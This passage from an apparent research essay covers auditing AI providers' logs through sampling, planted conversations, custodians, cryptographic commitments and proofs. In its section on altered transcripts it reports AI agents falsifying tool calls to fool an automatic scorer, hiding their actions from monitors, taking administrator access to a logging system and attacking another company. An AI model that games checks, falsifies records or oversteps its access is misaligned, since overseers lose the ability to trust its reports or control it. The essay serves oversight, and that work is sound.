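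If the auditor had found no relevant conversations in the 3,000, that would have been weak support for a clean report, though the provider might reasonably have asked for one. With an elusion rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain no relevant conversation about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore can't rule out nearly 20,000 missed conversations at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean a recall of about 20%.

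Lawyers have often overlooked this. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe "an odd fixation" in their field on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that such phrases are just an impressive way of saying that someone drew a random sample of about 2,400. Two percentage points of 20 million conversations is 400,000, which is 80 times as many as the search found. The margin is smaller when very few records are relevant, but even if a sample of 2,399 contained no relevant records, the search could still have missed about 25,000.

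To show with 95% confidence that recall was at least 80%, the auditor would have to read about 48,000 rejected conversations and find none relevant. At two minutes each, that would take one person most of a working year. An AI model can do a first pass, but it should be a different model from the one that ran the search, which would probably overlook the same conversations.

Estimating recall precisely takes even more reading. Yang and colleagues note that an estimate within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. In the example, where one conversation in 800 is harmful, the auditor would need to read about 308,000 conversations. For something as rare as the 24 copied passages in OpenAI's 20 million conversations, the sample would have to be 16 times the size of the collection.

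The 5,000 conversations that the search found also need checking. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that sampling only the rejected documents can overestimate recall, and advises lawyers to sample the accepted ones too. If 1,000 of the 5,000 turned out to be harmless, recall would be 4,000 out of 24,000, or 17%. Reviewers should not know which pile a conversation came from, because those who expect the rejected pile to be harmless will tend to miss harmful conversations in it.

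Yang and colleagues also describe Cormack and Grossman's method for deciding when to stop a search. The lawyers read random documents until they have ten relevant ones, hide those ten from the search, and run the search until it has found them all. An auditor could adapt this to a search that has already finished. In the example, the auditor would need to read about 8,000 conversations to collect ten harmful ones, and a search with 20% recall would have found about two of them. A search with 70% recall would find all ten less than 3% of the time, so finding all ten would be good evidence that recall was above 70%.

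The auditor should also choose which conversations to sample, because a provider that picks the "random" conversations can leave out awkward ones. The provider should first finalize the numbered list of records, for example with a cryptographic commitment that would expose any later change, and the auditor should then choose the numbers to sample.

### Why rare events need both a search and a sample

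The same 3,000 conversations are too few to measure a rare harm well, but they are enough to measure something common. If one conversation in ten concerns health, a random sample of that size will contain about 300 health conversations, and the auditor will know the rate to within about one percentage point.

| How often it happens | Expected cases in 3,000 | Chance of seeing none | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one |
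|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 300 | Almost zero | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | Almost zero | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.003 | 99.7% | About 3 million |

Auditors usually care most about events in the lower rows, such as an agent breaking into another company. A search is the only practical way to find these events because it can scan every record. But the results don't show how many cases the search missed, so the auditor also needs a sample to estimate that number.

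The auditor can use the search to choose a more useful sample. Suppose the provider's classifier scores every conversation for how likely it is to contain harmful advice, and the 5,000 hits are those above a threshold. Missed cases will tend to score just below it. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 misses are among the 200,000 rejected conversations with the highest scores. If the auditor reads a random 1,000 of those 200,000, it will find about 75 harmful ones and can estimate the number of misses in the group to within about 3,300.

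The auditor can draw the other 2,000 conversations it reads from the remaining 19.8 million. It will probably find no misses there, but thousands could remain among conversations that scored low, such as bad advice in a language the classifier handles poorly. The auditor has located most of the misses with the same amount of reading, but it can't put a tight upper limit on the total.

### Planting test conversations

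A sample of the records the search rejected can show only what the search missed among the records it covered. The sample won't include conversations that the system never recorded or that are in a database the provider forgot about. To test every step from recording to retrieval, the auditor can create some conversations itself and check whether they appear in the records the provider hands over.

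For the pharmacy, the auditor's staff could open ordinary customer accounts in November and ask 100 questions about missed tablets, some in Swedish and some through the phone app, keeping their own copies with exact times. In December the auditor would ask for every conversation about a missed dose and count how many of the 100 are included. If 60 are, the process probably returns between 50% and 70% of conversations like these. The auditor may also be able to tell why some are missing. If nearly all the phone app conversations are absent, for example, the provider has probably overlooked the app's separate log.

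Planted records test only the kinds of conversation that someone thought to plant. The provider must not be able to recognize them, so a hundred questions from one new account on one afternoon would be a poor test. The auditor has to remove the planted records before calculating any rate. They work better for customer conversations than for internal agents, because an outsider can open a chatbot account but can't start an agent on the company's research computers.

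GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their own monitors in a similar way, by writing artificial transcripts of misbehavior and checking whether the monitors flag them. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag those transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters and reach a human reviewer. An auditor should count the planted records in the data it receives, because a search could match all 100 planted records and a privacy filter could then discard 40 of them.

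OpenAI has also checked its monitor against real cases. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as other cases. This is a tracing test with employees' reports as the outside list. The result is reassuring about behavior that people notice, but employees are unlikely to report an agent that hid what it was doing, so the list would miss such cases.

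### Checking the logs against bills and other counts

Providers charge business customers by the token, so an auditor can add up the tokens in the logs and compare the total with the bill. If the pharmacy chain paid for 1.2 billion tokens in November and the logs contain 1.08 billion, a tenth of the tokens are missing. If all the missing tokens are from three days, the auditor can ask about those days.

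Customers' bills also come from the provider, but they are harder to falsify than search results. Customers complain when a provider overcharges them, and a provider that hid conversations by leaving them off the bill would lose the revenue from them. Free users have no bills, so the auditor would have to rely on the provider's usage counters for their conversations.

Auditors can't detect a few missing records by comparing totals. If Marta's conversation used 2,000 tokens, it made up only 1/600,000 of the pharmacy's bill, and ordinary differences in how two systems count tokens would hide its absence.

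A coverage percentage depends on which traffic the company counts. OpenAI has said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring, IT Brief UK reported. In October 2026 METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could reach only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running its stronger models (GPT-5.5 and above), according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two figures count different traffic, so both may be right. An auditor who hears that coverage is nearly complete should ask for a count of all agent traffic, taken from a system the monitoring team doesn't run.

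Comparing two records entry by entry can catch much smaller gaps, and Dai and colleagues measured how well it works. They ran coding agents in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, that kept its own ledger of everything passing between the harness and the model. They then altered copies of the harness's logs by removing an entry, changing one or adding a false one. A program looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two records.

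Comparing altered logs in five formats with the ledger caught 109 of 115 changes. On further runs with another company's model, with every rule fixed before the logs existed, the comparison caught 64 of 66 changes, and its check for false entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. AI models that read the logs without the ledger did far worse. The model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean logs. Another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the clean logs. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the changes.

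The researchers made the alterations themselves, and their agents worked for at most seven minutes. In the first test, the program also flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs until the researchers extended its list of harmless differences. The second test answers that concern, though it covered only three harnesses. A provider with millions of long agent runs would have more kinds of harmless differences to sort out, but comparing logs entry by entry still seems much more reliable than reading them carefully.

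Someone outside the audited company may already hold the second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. If the audited company runs its agents on another company's model, the auditor can ask that company for its copies. If the provider is under audit, its customers may hold the matching records. If a provider runs agents on its own model, there may be no outsider to ask.

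The company can prepare for a completeness test when it builds the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends sending every external action through a control point that records the action before carrying it out. The auditor would then test whether any action can get around the control point, which is easier than looking for records that may never have existed.

### When more records don't help

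Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that when an auditor doubts a finding, getting more data helps answer some questions but not others.

In one study, simulated auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, and getting more answers from the model usually helped them most. Going from four answers to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use them. Access to the model's internal workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Estimating how often something common happens in deployment logs is a similar problem, so a larger random sample is the right thing to request.

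In another experiment, a simulated developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question than the auditor had asked. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many they collected. They did better when they could also see the model's internal calculations, which are harder to fake consistently. A provider could similarly alter its logs by replacing a harmful answer with a plausible harmless one, and an auditor couldn't detect the change just by reading more logs of the same kind.

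The third experiment tested whether an auditor could tell from a transcript that a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal calculations, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer of those calculations. With 3,000 transcripts and the one layer, it was 0.98. On kinds of lie that were not in the detector's training data, the average score was only 0.67, even with the most data and full access. A detector built for one kind of deception may therefore miss a new kind, and the best mix of data and access may differ from one question to the next.

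### Transcripts that the agents had altered

AI agents, as well as providers, can falsify logs. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, so those transcripts didn't match what the computer had done. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

The cases that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. The true number is probably higher, because METR knows its search missed some, including one by the agent that started the message board. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, though it acknowledges that good enough falsification might be undetectable. It argues that if agents had gone from crude tests to undetectable tampering, there would have been cases in between. This argument is reasonable for these agents, which had developed their techniques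 over a few days and advertised them to one another.

None of the completeness tests would catch a falsified tool call, because the transcript is present, its messages trace correctly and its tokens match the bill. A commitment made later would only preserve the false version. Even a seal applied at the time doesn't help if the software writing the log records false entries. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false logs in 28 runs while adding its own chain of fingerprints, and the chain passed its check every time.

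The agents' written reasoning was a better guide to tampering. METR found that the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to falsify their reasoning, where they often discussed the tampering openly. A provider that removes the chain of thought to protect trade secrets would therefore also remove some of the best evidence that the rest of the transcript is false.

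An auditor can also look for an action's effects outside the transcript. In another test by Dai and colleagues, a harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The ledger of the model's traffic contained the same false result because that was what the model was shown. But the sandbox had separately recorded how each program ended, and that record exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

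Comparing the logs with a second record works only if the agent can't change that record too. In the Hugging Face case, Artifactory was the obvious place to check the agents' downloads and messages, but the agents had administrator access to it by the end of the period under investigation.

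## Putting a neutral party between provider and auditor

A provider can send its logs to a custodian, a neutral party that serves both the provider and the auditor, to create a second record outside the provider's control.

A custodian also helps when the evaluator needs to learn something the model's owner wants to keep private, and vice versa. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "mutual privacy problem."

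In an audit of the pharmacy's chatbot, Marta's conversation belongs to both *P_M* and *R_E*, because the provider has to protect it and the auditor needs to read it. The auditor's program belongs to both *P_E* and *R_M*, because the auditor would rather keep it secret and the provider wants to check it before it runs. If they deal directly, one side has to reveal what it is protecting, or the other has to go without seeing it. A custodian can see both the conversations and the program without showing either to the other side.

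### What a custodian does

Suppose the provider and the auditor agree in October that a custodian will hold the pharmacy's November logs. Each night the provider sends the day's conversations. The custodian counts them, stores a fingerprint of the batch and confirms what it received.

The nightly copy remains available after the provider deletes its own records at 30 days. It also makes selective omission harder, since the provider sends the records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will ask about. A provider that picks out records in January, after complaints have come in, can easily leave out a larger share of the harmful conversations than of the harmless ones. Copying everything each night mostly avoids this, though the provider could still forget to include the phone app's records.

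The custodian then checks who employs and pays the auditor, whether the auditor has ties to a competitor, and whether their questions fit the agreed scope. If it is satisfied, it opens an account for the auditor on its own computers, with invented records for testing their programs.

Before releasing any result, the custodian's staff check it for personal details and trade secrets. The provider can list in advance the kinds of secret it wants to protect, but the custodian applies the list. If there had been a custodian when OpenAI cut passages from METR and Redwood's report, the two groups could have appealed to someone who had read the passages and had no product to protect.

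The custodian also records every query, including who ran it, the text of the program, how many conversations it processed and what it returned. The provider can inspect this record for misuse, and the auditor can use it to show that they didn't run twenty searches and report only the worst result.

### Four forms of custodian

| Form | Where the logs are | Who runs the search |
|---|---|---|
| Independent archive | A copy at the archive | The auditor or the archive's staff |
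| Secure room or server | With whoever operates it | The auditor, who can look but not copy |
| Court-appointed neutral | With the neutral during the case | The neutral |
| Approving intermediary | With the provider | The provider, once the intermediary approves the query |

ICPSR, a social-science data archive at the University of Michigan, is a working example of an archive that also operates a secure server. When Meta opened a library of public Facebook and Instagram posts to researchers in 2023, ICPSR reviewed the applications. Researchers could analyze the posts in its virtual enclave, a remote desktop that didn't let them download the posts. Meta still decided what the library contained, and it left out posts from personal accounts with few followers. An archive also wouldn't have fixed the earlier Facebook data set that lacked half of the American users, because it would only have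 stored the flawed data securely.

On OpenSAFELY, the British platform for health records, researchers write programs using dummy data, the platform runs them on the real records, and trained checkers examine the resulting tables before releasing them. The platform also publishes the programs. But researchers can't read a patient's notes to find out why a figure looks odd. An auditor of chat logs often needs to read the conversation itself, for instance to learn whether a customer's doctor had already approved a double dose. A version for deployment logs would also need a reading room where the auditor could look at a small de-identified sample.

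OpenSAFELY also has an advantage that an AI audit lacks, because the companies that supply doctors' record software have little to gain or lose from a study of blood-pressure drugs. An AI provider has a lot to lose from an audit of its own logs, so the custodian has to watch the provider as closely as the auditors.

American judges can appoint a neutral expert called a special master. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014) recommended that the court overseeing US intelligence surveillance use special masters to help it with large or technical sets of material. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs.

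In the dispute over the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a special master could have run the publishers' searches, so the publishers didn't have to trust OpenAI to run them. To cover the seemingly irrelevant conversations that the judge also wanted, the special master could have drawn random samples and perhaps let both sides' experts read them. That would still have exposed far fewer people than handing over the whole set.

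Some intermediaries approve researchers or their projects but never hold the data. Beers and Toner describe a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. National regulators vet researchers in a similar way under the EU's Digital Services Act. Such vetting stops a company from refusing a question because it dislikes the likely answer, but the company still does the searching and can give an incomplete answer.

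### Have AI providers used one?

OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute came close to using an intermediary. The software ran only code that both sides had approved, and either side could block any calculation. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours after setup, but it didn't involve deployment logs.

The news publishers, METR and Redwood, and the research groups in Anthropic's pilot all dealt with the AI company directly, without a custodian. These are the best-documented cases of outsiders examining an AI company's logs, but a provider could have used a custodian under a confidential contract without the public knowing.

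Amazon and Google store some of Anthropic's logs in their clouds, but they would make poor custodians because they sell access to Anthropic's models and build their own.

### Who should hold America's phone records

The US government had to choose among similar arrangements after 2013, when former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of nearly every call handled by certain telephone companies. The records gave phone numbers and the times and lengths of calls, but not names or what people said. The NSA was in roughly the auditor's position, since it wanted to search records that other organizations had created. It had chosen the equivalent of a handover.

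NSA analysts could start a search only from a phone number that they had good reason to link to terrorism, but the agency unintentionally broke this rule. According to the President's Review Group, a panel that Barack Obama appointed after the leaks, the supervising court learned in March 2009 of an automatic "alert list". The NSA had compared incoming records with that list for two and a half years, and almost 90% of the numbers on it didn't meet the standard. The agency's director conceded that "no single person" had a complete understanding of the system. The court then approved searches one by one until September 2009.

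A custodian's record of queries has to include the searches that software runs automatically and the number of people each search reached. In 2012 the NSA searched from only 288 phone numbers, and those searches led to 12 tips to the FBI. But each search returned a number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and in a few cases their contacts too. The Review Group calculated that if every number had 100 contacts, a single search would reach 10,000 numbers at the second step and a million at the third.

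In December 2013 the group recommended that the government stop storing the records and either leave them with the phone companies or give them to a private third party. It preferred the companies, and would have turned to a third party only if searching each company separately had seriously undermined the program, the program had proved substantially valuable, and Congress had expressly authorized the third party.

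In a speech on 17 January 2014, published as the White House's *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs*, Obama described problems with both options. He said that relying on the companies might force them to change their procedures in ways that raised new privacy concerns. He also said that a third party would be doing the government's work with "more expense, more legal ambiguity, potentially less accountability", and he doubted that the public would feel any better protected.

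Medine's board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, so it proposed the simpler solution of ending the program and deleting the database, without making phone companies keep records for longer. The government could still have asked the companies for particular records.

In February 2014 the administration looked for a third party, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2014) asking whether services already on the market could replace the program without the government holding the data. Nextgov's *ODNI enlists telecoms to find metadata storage solution* (2014) quotes the office's interest in "non-government maintenance of that data".

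By late March Obama had decided to leave the records with the phone companies. Under the White House's *The Administration's Proposal for Ending the Section 215 Bulk Telephony Metadata Program* (2014), the companies would keep the records for as long as they already did and search them when a judge approved a particular number. A court could also order the companies to deliver the results quickly and in a usable format.

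*Obama abandons telephone data spying reform proposal* (Hosenball and Strobel, 2015) reported in January 2015 that the administration considered it unworkable, for legal and practical reasons, to have a private third party hold the data. A senior official mentioned security risks and the cost of moving the data, and said that having the phone companies keep it would cost the government little. The account of why the third party was rejected relies on unnamed officials, but the government's own documents confirm the choice of the phone companies.

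Congress passed the change in June 2015. According to PBS's *NSA deletion of call records raising questions*, the law left the data with the phone companies and let the NSA query it. Three years later, the agency announced that it was deleting every call record it had acquired under the new system. Analysts had noticed irregularities in some of the phone companies' data, and the NSA had received records it had no authority to hold. NSA (2018) said that the agency could not feasibly separate the good records from the bad, and that it had addressed the root cause.

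Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later wrote that the errors had come back despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them, that the program had cost over $100 million in three years, and that it was now dormant. Leaving the records with the companies had proved expensive and complicated, though nobody knows what using a third party would have cost.

The decision to leave phone records with the phone companies is weaker evidence against custodians for AI logs than it first appears, because the two best reasons for it don't apply. Nobody was investigating the phone companies, so they had little reason to hide a call, and federal rules already required them to keep billing records for 18 months. An AI provider is the subject of the audit, and it may delete the relevant conversations after 30 days.

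The deletion in 2018 is a better warning, because a third party would have received the same faulty data. Suppose a provider accidentally sends a custodian conversations from a customer with a zero-retention contract. The custodian can remove just that customer's conversations if every record is labeled with its source, its batch and the permission that covers it. If the records are mixed together without labels, it may have to delete a whole month of them.

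### A second place to steal from

A custodian that holds copies of the logs gives thieves another target. If the provider and the custodian each have an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in over a year, the chance that at least one is broken into is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. An archive serving five AI companies would be especially tempting. Police and litigants might also ask the custodian for records they would otherwise have had to request from each provider.

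Most audits don't need a large archive. A custodian could hold one random sample for a single audit and then delete it, or leave the records with the provider and only approve the auditor's searches.

Splitting the encryption key would help too. Suppose the provider, the custodian and a regulator each hold one part, and any two parts open the copy. If a thief has a 2% chance of stealing each part, again independently, the chance of getting at least two is

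*3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012*

The risk is about 0.12%, far below the 2% risk with a single key. The provider also can't block an audit by withholding its part, because the custodian and the regulator can open the copy without it. The protection is weaker during an audit, since the custodian has to unlock the records to search them.

### Who pays and who appoints

The Review Group thought the government should reimburse phone companies that had to keep records for longer. In the White House's *Background Conference Call on the Bulk Telephone Metadata Program*, an official expected the government to also compensate the companies for answering searches, as it already did for other court orders. AI auditors are often small nonprofits that can't afford to pay for the information they want, so the provider will probably pay instead.

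A custodian that the provider pays and can dismiss isn't very neutral. The provider and auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the custodian together for a fixed term, with the whole fee paid by the provider at the start and no early termination unless both agree. A regulator could appoint the custodian instead, but government involvement raises privacy concerns. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, then chaired by David Medine, warned that a government holding a whole nation's calling records shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens. People disclose far more to chatbots than calling records contain.

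Even a well-chosen custodian may come to favor one side over time. Only a few companies run the most advanced models, so losing one as a client could cost a specialist custodian much of its income. The surveillance court had a related weakness, because it heard only from government lawyers. Former judges told Medine's board that hearing one side was fine for individual requests, but that judges would make much better decisions about new programs if they also heard an opposing view. The board proposed a panel of private lawyers who could argue for privacy when the court invited them.

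A custodian hears from the provider and the auditor, but not from users like Marta. The provider may object to a search to protect her privacy, or it may use her privacy as an excuse, as the publishers accused OpenAI of doing. A representative whose only job is to speak for users would make it easier for the custodian to tell which is happening. The representative could review new kinds of search, such as the first request to follow individual accounts across months, but not routine counts.

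### Delay

Each check takes time, and an investigator may need an answer the same day. Under surveillance law, a senior official could approve an emergency search at once, and the government then had seven days to justify it to the court. A custodian could likewise allow an approved auditor to run an urgent search inside its system, let nothing leave until the review is done, and suspend the auditor if the search proves unjustified.

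Choosing a custodian after an incident would probably delay the audit further. OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood eight days after it announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Finding a neutral party, signing a three-way contract and moving the data in that time would have been hard. Providers and auditors therefore need to choose a custodian before an incident.

### What the provider never sends

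A custodian can't tell whether the provider failed to record a conversation or changed one before sending it. When it confirms the November logs, it confirms only that it still has what it received. Readers may take this to mean more, so the custodian's certificate should give the number of records, their dates and the systems they came from, and state that the provider chose those systems.

The custodian can test whether the logs are complete without warning the provider, by checking that the auditor's planted conversations arrived and comparing the token count with the bill. It can also compare records from companies that don't want to show them to each other. The pharmacy chain could deposit its own log of the chatbot, and the custodian could match it with the provider's copy and report only the differences. Beers and Toner mention a similar arrangement for official statistics, in which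 OpenMined is helping the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyze their data jointly while keeping it private.

When agents work inside the provider, no customer has a second copy of the records, so it is more useful for a custodian to start copying them early. If a custodian had been copying OpenAI's Artifactory system every night since May, the investigators could have read the agents' early messages, which OpenAI erased, and compared each night's copy with the last to look for edits. The agents would also have had to break into the custodian's systems to hide a change. But OpenAI would have had to give an outsider a continually updated copy of part of its research systems, and it would probably agree only if the copy stayed encrypted until an incident justified opening it.

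## Proving that an answer came from the real logs

A custodian protects the logs by holding its own copy. A provider can offer part of the same protection by publishing a short fingerprint of its logs each night, without sending anyone a record. An auditor can later use the fingerprint to check that a record, or an answer calculated from many records, matches the logs as they stood that night.

### One fingerprint for 20 million records

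A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, usually 32 bytes. If one letter of the text changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

To commit to November's logs, the provider hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this pairing until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The provider publishes the root somewhere it can't edit later, or gives it to the auditor.

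Suppose the logs hold 20 million conversations and the auditor asks for Marta's. The provider hands over the conversation and the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the conversation, combines the result with the first neighboring hash, hashes again, and repeats this up to the top of the tree. If the final result equals the published root, Marta's conversation was in the logs, word for word, on the day of publication. If the provider had changed "take two tablets" to "take one tablet", the result would not match the root. Twenty million is between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, so the tree has 25 levels and the proof needs 25 hashes, or about 800 bytes.

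The provider should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who had the hash of a short record could guess its text and check the guess by hashing it. Redacting even one word also changes a record's hash. The provider can hash each field or sentence separately, so that it can withhold one and still prove that the rest is authentic.

*Right to History* (2026) describes the best-known use of this technique, Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It now covers billions of certificates. Its logs are append-only, meaning operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Each time an operator publishes a new root, it can prove that the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

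Chat logs are messier than lists of certificates, because people delete conversations and ask for new answers to old questions. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree for each user's account that allows for these changes. Each exchange includes the hash of the one before it. A regenerated answer starts a new branch, and a deleted conversation leaves a marker in its place. In a test with 21 KB of text, the security data added only 0.9% to the storage needed. The system is a prototype. Xing and colleagues write that existing chat platforms give people no reliable way to verify what a model generated and when.

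In their design, the user's device and the provider's server both sign the root. A provider's signature alone would be weaker evidence. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that nobody can forge entries in a signed log without the signing key, but in an audit the provider has the key. The paper also proves that two different sequences of entries can't practically end in the same hash. That result holds even if the provider is dishonest, which is why the provider has to publish the hash and not just sign its records.

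### What happened before the root

A commitment, like a custodian's certificate, doesn't show that the provider recorded everything. A provider that publishes a root at midnight could delete an embarrassing conversation at eleven that evening. Publishing every minute would leave less time for this. Under a design like that of Xing and colleagues, Marta's phone would hold a signed root that covered her conversation, but she would have to come forward with it to expose the deletion.

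The commitment also helps detect only changes made after the provider makes it. The news publishers suing OpenAI allege that the company replaced some of the conversations it had chosen for their sample. If OpenAI had published a root when it chose them, the publishers could have tested this quickly. Auditors still need completeness tests, such as planting conversations, to find anything that went missing before the provider published the root.

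Providers might accept a nightly root more readily than a custodian's nightly copy, since a root reveals nothing about what the logs contain. Recording one would take little effort and could help settle an unforeseen dispute.

### Fetching records in secret

A provider that knows which records an auditor will check can clean them up first. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the ads it found in Japan. This was cheaper than checking ads systematically.

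Private information retrieval would have hidden the searches. The provider arranges its records in a grid. The auditor writes a list with a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for every other column, then encrypts each entry so that the provider can't tell the 1 from the 0s. The provider multiplies the whole grid by the encrypted list, which this kind of encryption allows. The columns multiplied by 0 drop out, and the auditor decrypts the result to get its column. The provider processes every column without learning which one the auditor wanted.

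Godinot and colleagues consider a regulator checking whether a model gives yes answers to two groups of people at similar rates. The company doesn't want to fix its model, so it changes some of the answers it gives the regulator. If the true gap between the groups is *d*, the permitted gap is *ε* and the smaller group in the audit has *n* people, the company has to change at least *(d − ε)n* answers. With 200 people in each group and a gap one percentage point over the limit, it needs to change only two answers.

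In one protocol, the company and the regulator first agree on a list of cases longer than the regulator will check. The company records its answer to every case and commits to the whole table. The regulator then fetches the answers for a random part of the list without revealing which part. It already knows the true answers to some cases, called canaries, perhaps because it asked about them as an ordinary customer. If the company's answer to a canary is wrong, the regulator has caught it giving a false answer.

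Fetching takes little time and bandwidth. One query took 28 milliseconds and 290 KB of traffic for a 128 MB table, and 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MB for an 8 GB table.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for three public data sets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its unfairness. The largest gap was between racial groups in COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. The company would have to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in a secret one. The regulator's chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries, and from 11% to 21% with five. On a set of tweets labeled for hate speech, where one language group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, even with 50 canaries.

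The gain depends on how cautious the company is. Removing the COMPAS gap entirely would take 156 changes, but a company willing to take more risk could remove half the gap across the longer list by changing about 78 of its 2,778 answers. That is 2.8% of the list, the same share as 39 of the 1,389 answers in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would be no more likely to catch it. The company would pass about half the time, depending on which cases the regulator drew. Secrecy still helps, because a company that knows the audit cases can make sure it passes, but the regulator shouldn't count on secrecy to double the chance of detection.

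The researchers tested tables of short predictions, and nobody appears to have tried the method on chat logs. If 20 million conversations averaged 30 KB each, the table would be about 70 times the size of the largest one they timed. If computing time kept growing in proportion to table size, each fetch would take over three minutes, and 3,000 fetches would take one machine about a week. Fetching the provider's labels would be much easier, because 20 million yes-or-no labels fit in 2.5 MB. An auditor could plant conversations and then secretly look up how the provider's classifier had labeled them.

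Secret fetching also creates a privacy risk. Because the provider can't see which records the auditor reads, it can't tell if the auditor is looking up a neighbor. It can only limit the number of fetches or remove personal details from the whole table beforehand.

### Proving a count without showing the records

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince an auditor that it carried out a particular calculation on committed data, without revealing the data. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that the provider first rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, then proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them.

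Suppose the provider labels each of 20 million conversations 1 if the chatbot advised a double dose and 0 if it didn't. It commits to the labels and reports that they add up to 500. The auditor can verify the total in 25 rounds using a method called sumcheck, because each round halves the number of terms left to add. In every round, the auditor sends a random number and the provider replies with a short formula that has to agree with its previous reply. A provider that reported a false total would almost certainly contradict itself.

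This part looks computationally feasible. Xia and colleagues cite a system that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to 268 million values and prove a statement about them, and there are fewer than a tenth as many labels.

Proving that each label is right takes the most computation. If a language model did the labeling, the provider has to prove that it ran the agreed model on the real conversation, which means proving billions of multiplications. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, makes such proofs much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA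 escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve still uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

The table compares it with three other systems. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies from small models. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for the startup Attestable come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The hardware and text lengths differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

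| System | Model | Speed of proving | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one pass | 2.4 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and a small Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | Under 0.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds |

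At FlashProve's speed, proving the labels on 20 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take one processor almost six years, or 1,000 processors about two days. An auditor could avoid nearly all of this work by having the provider commit to all its labels first, then choosing 3,000 at random for the provider to prove. Proving those would take one processor about eight hours, and checking the proofs would take about 14 hours.

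Like any random sample, this one could miss rare cases. A provider hiding 90 harmful conversations in a million would need to falsify only 90 labels, and the sample would detect this about 24% of the time. Sample-based proofs therefore work best against widespread cheating.

### Why no provider can prove last month's logs

FlashProve is meant to show a customer which model wrote a reply, so it hides the model's weights, while the person checking the proof has the prompt and the reply. An auditor who already has Marta's conversation could run the classifier on it, so a proof for a log audit would instead have to hide the conversation, though the classifier could be public.

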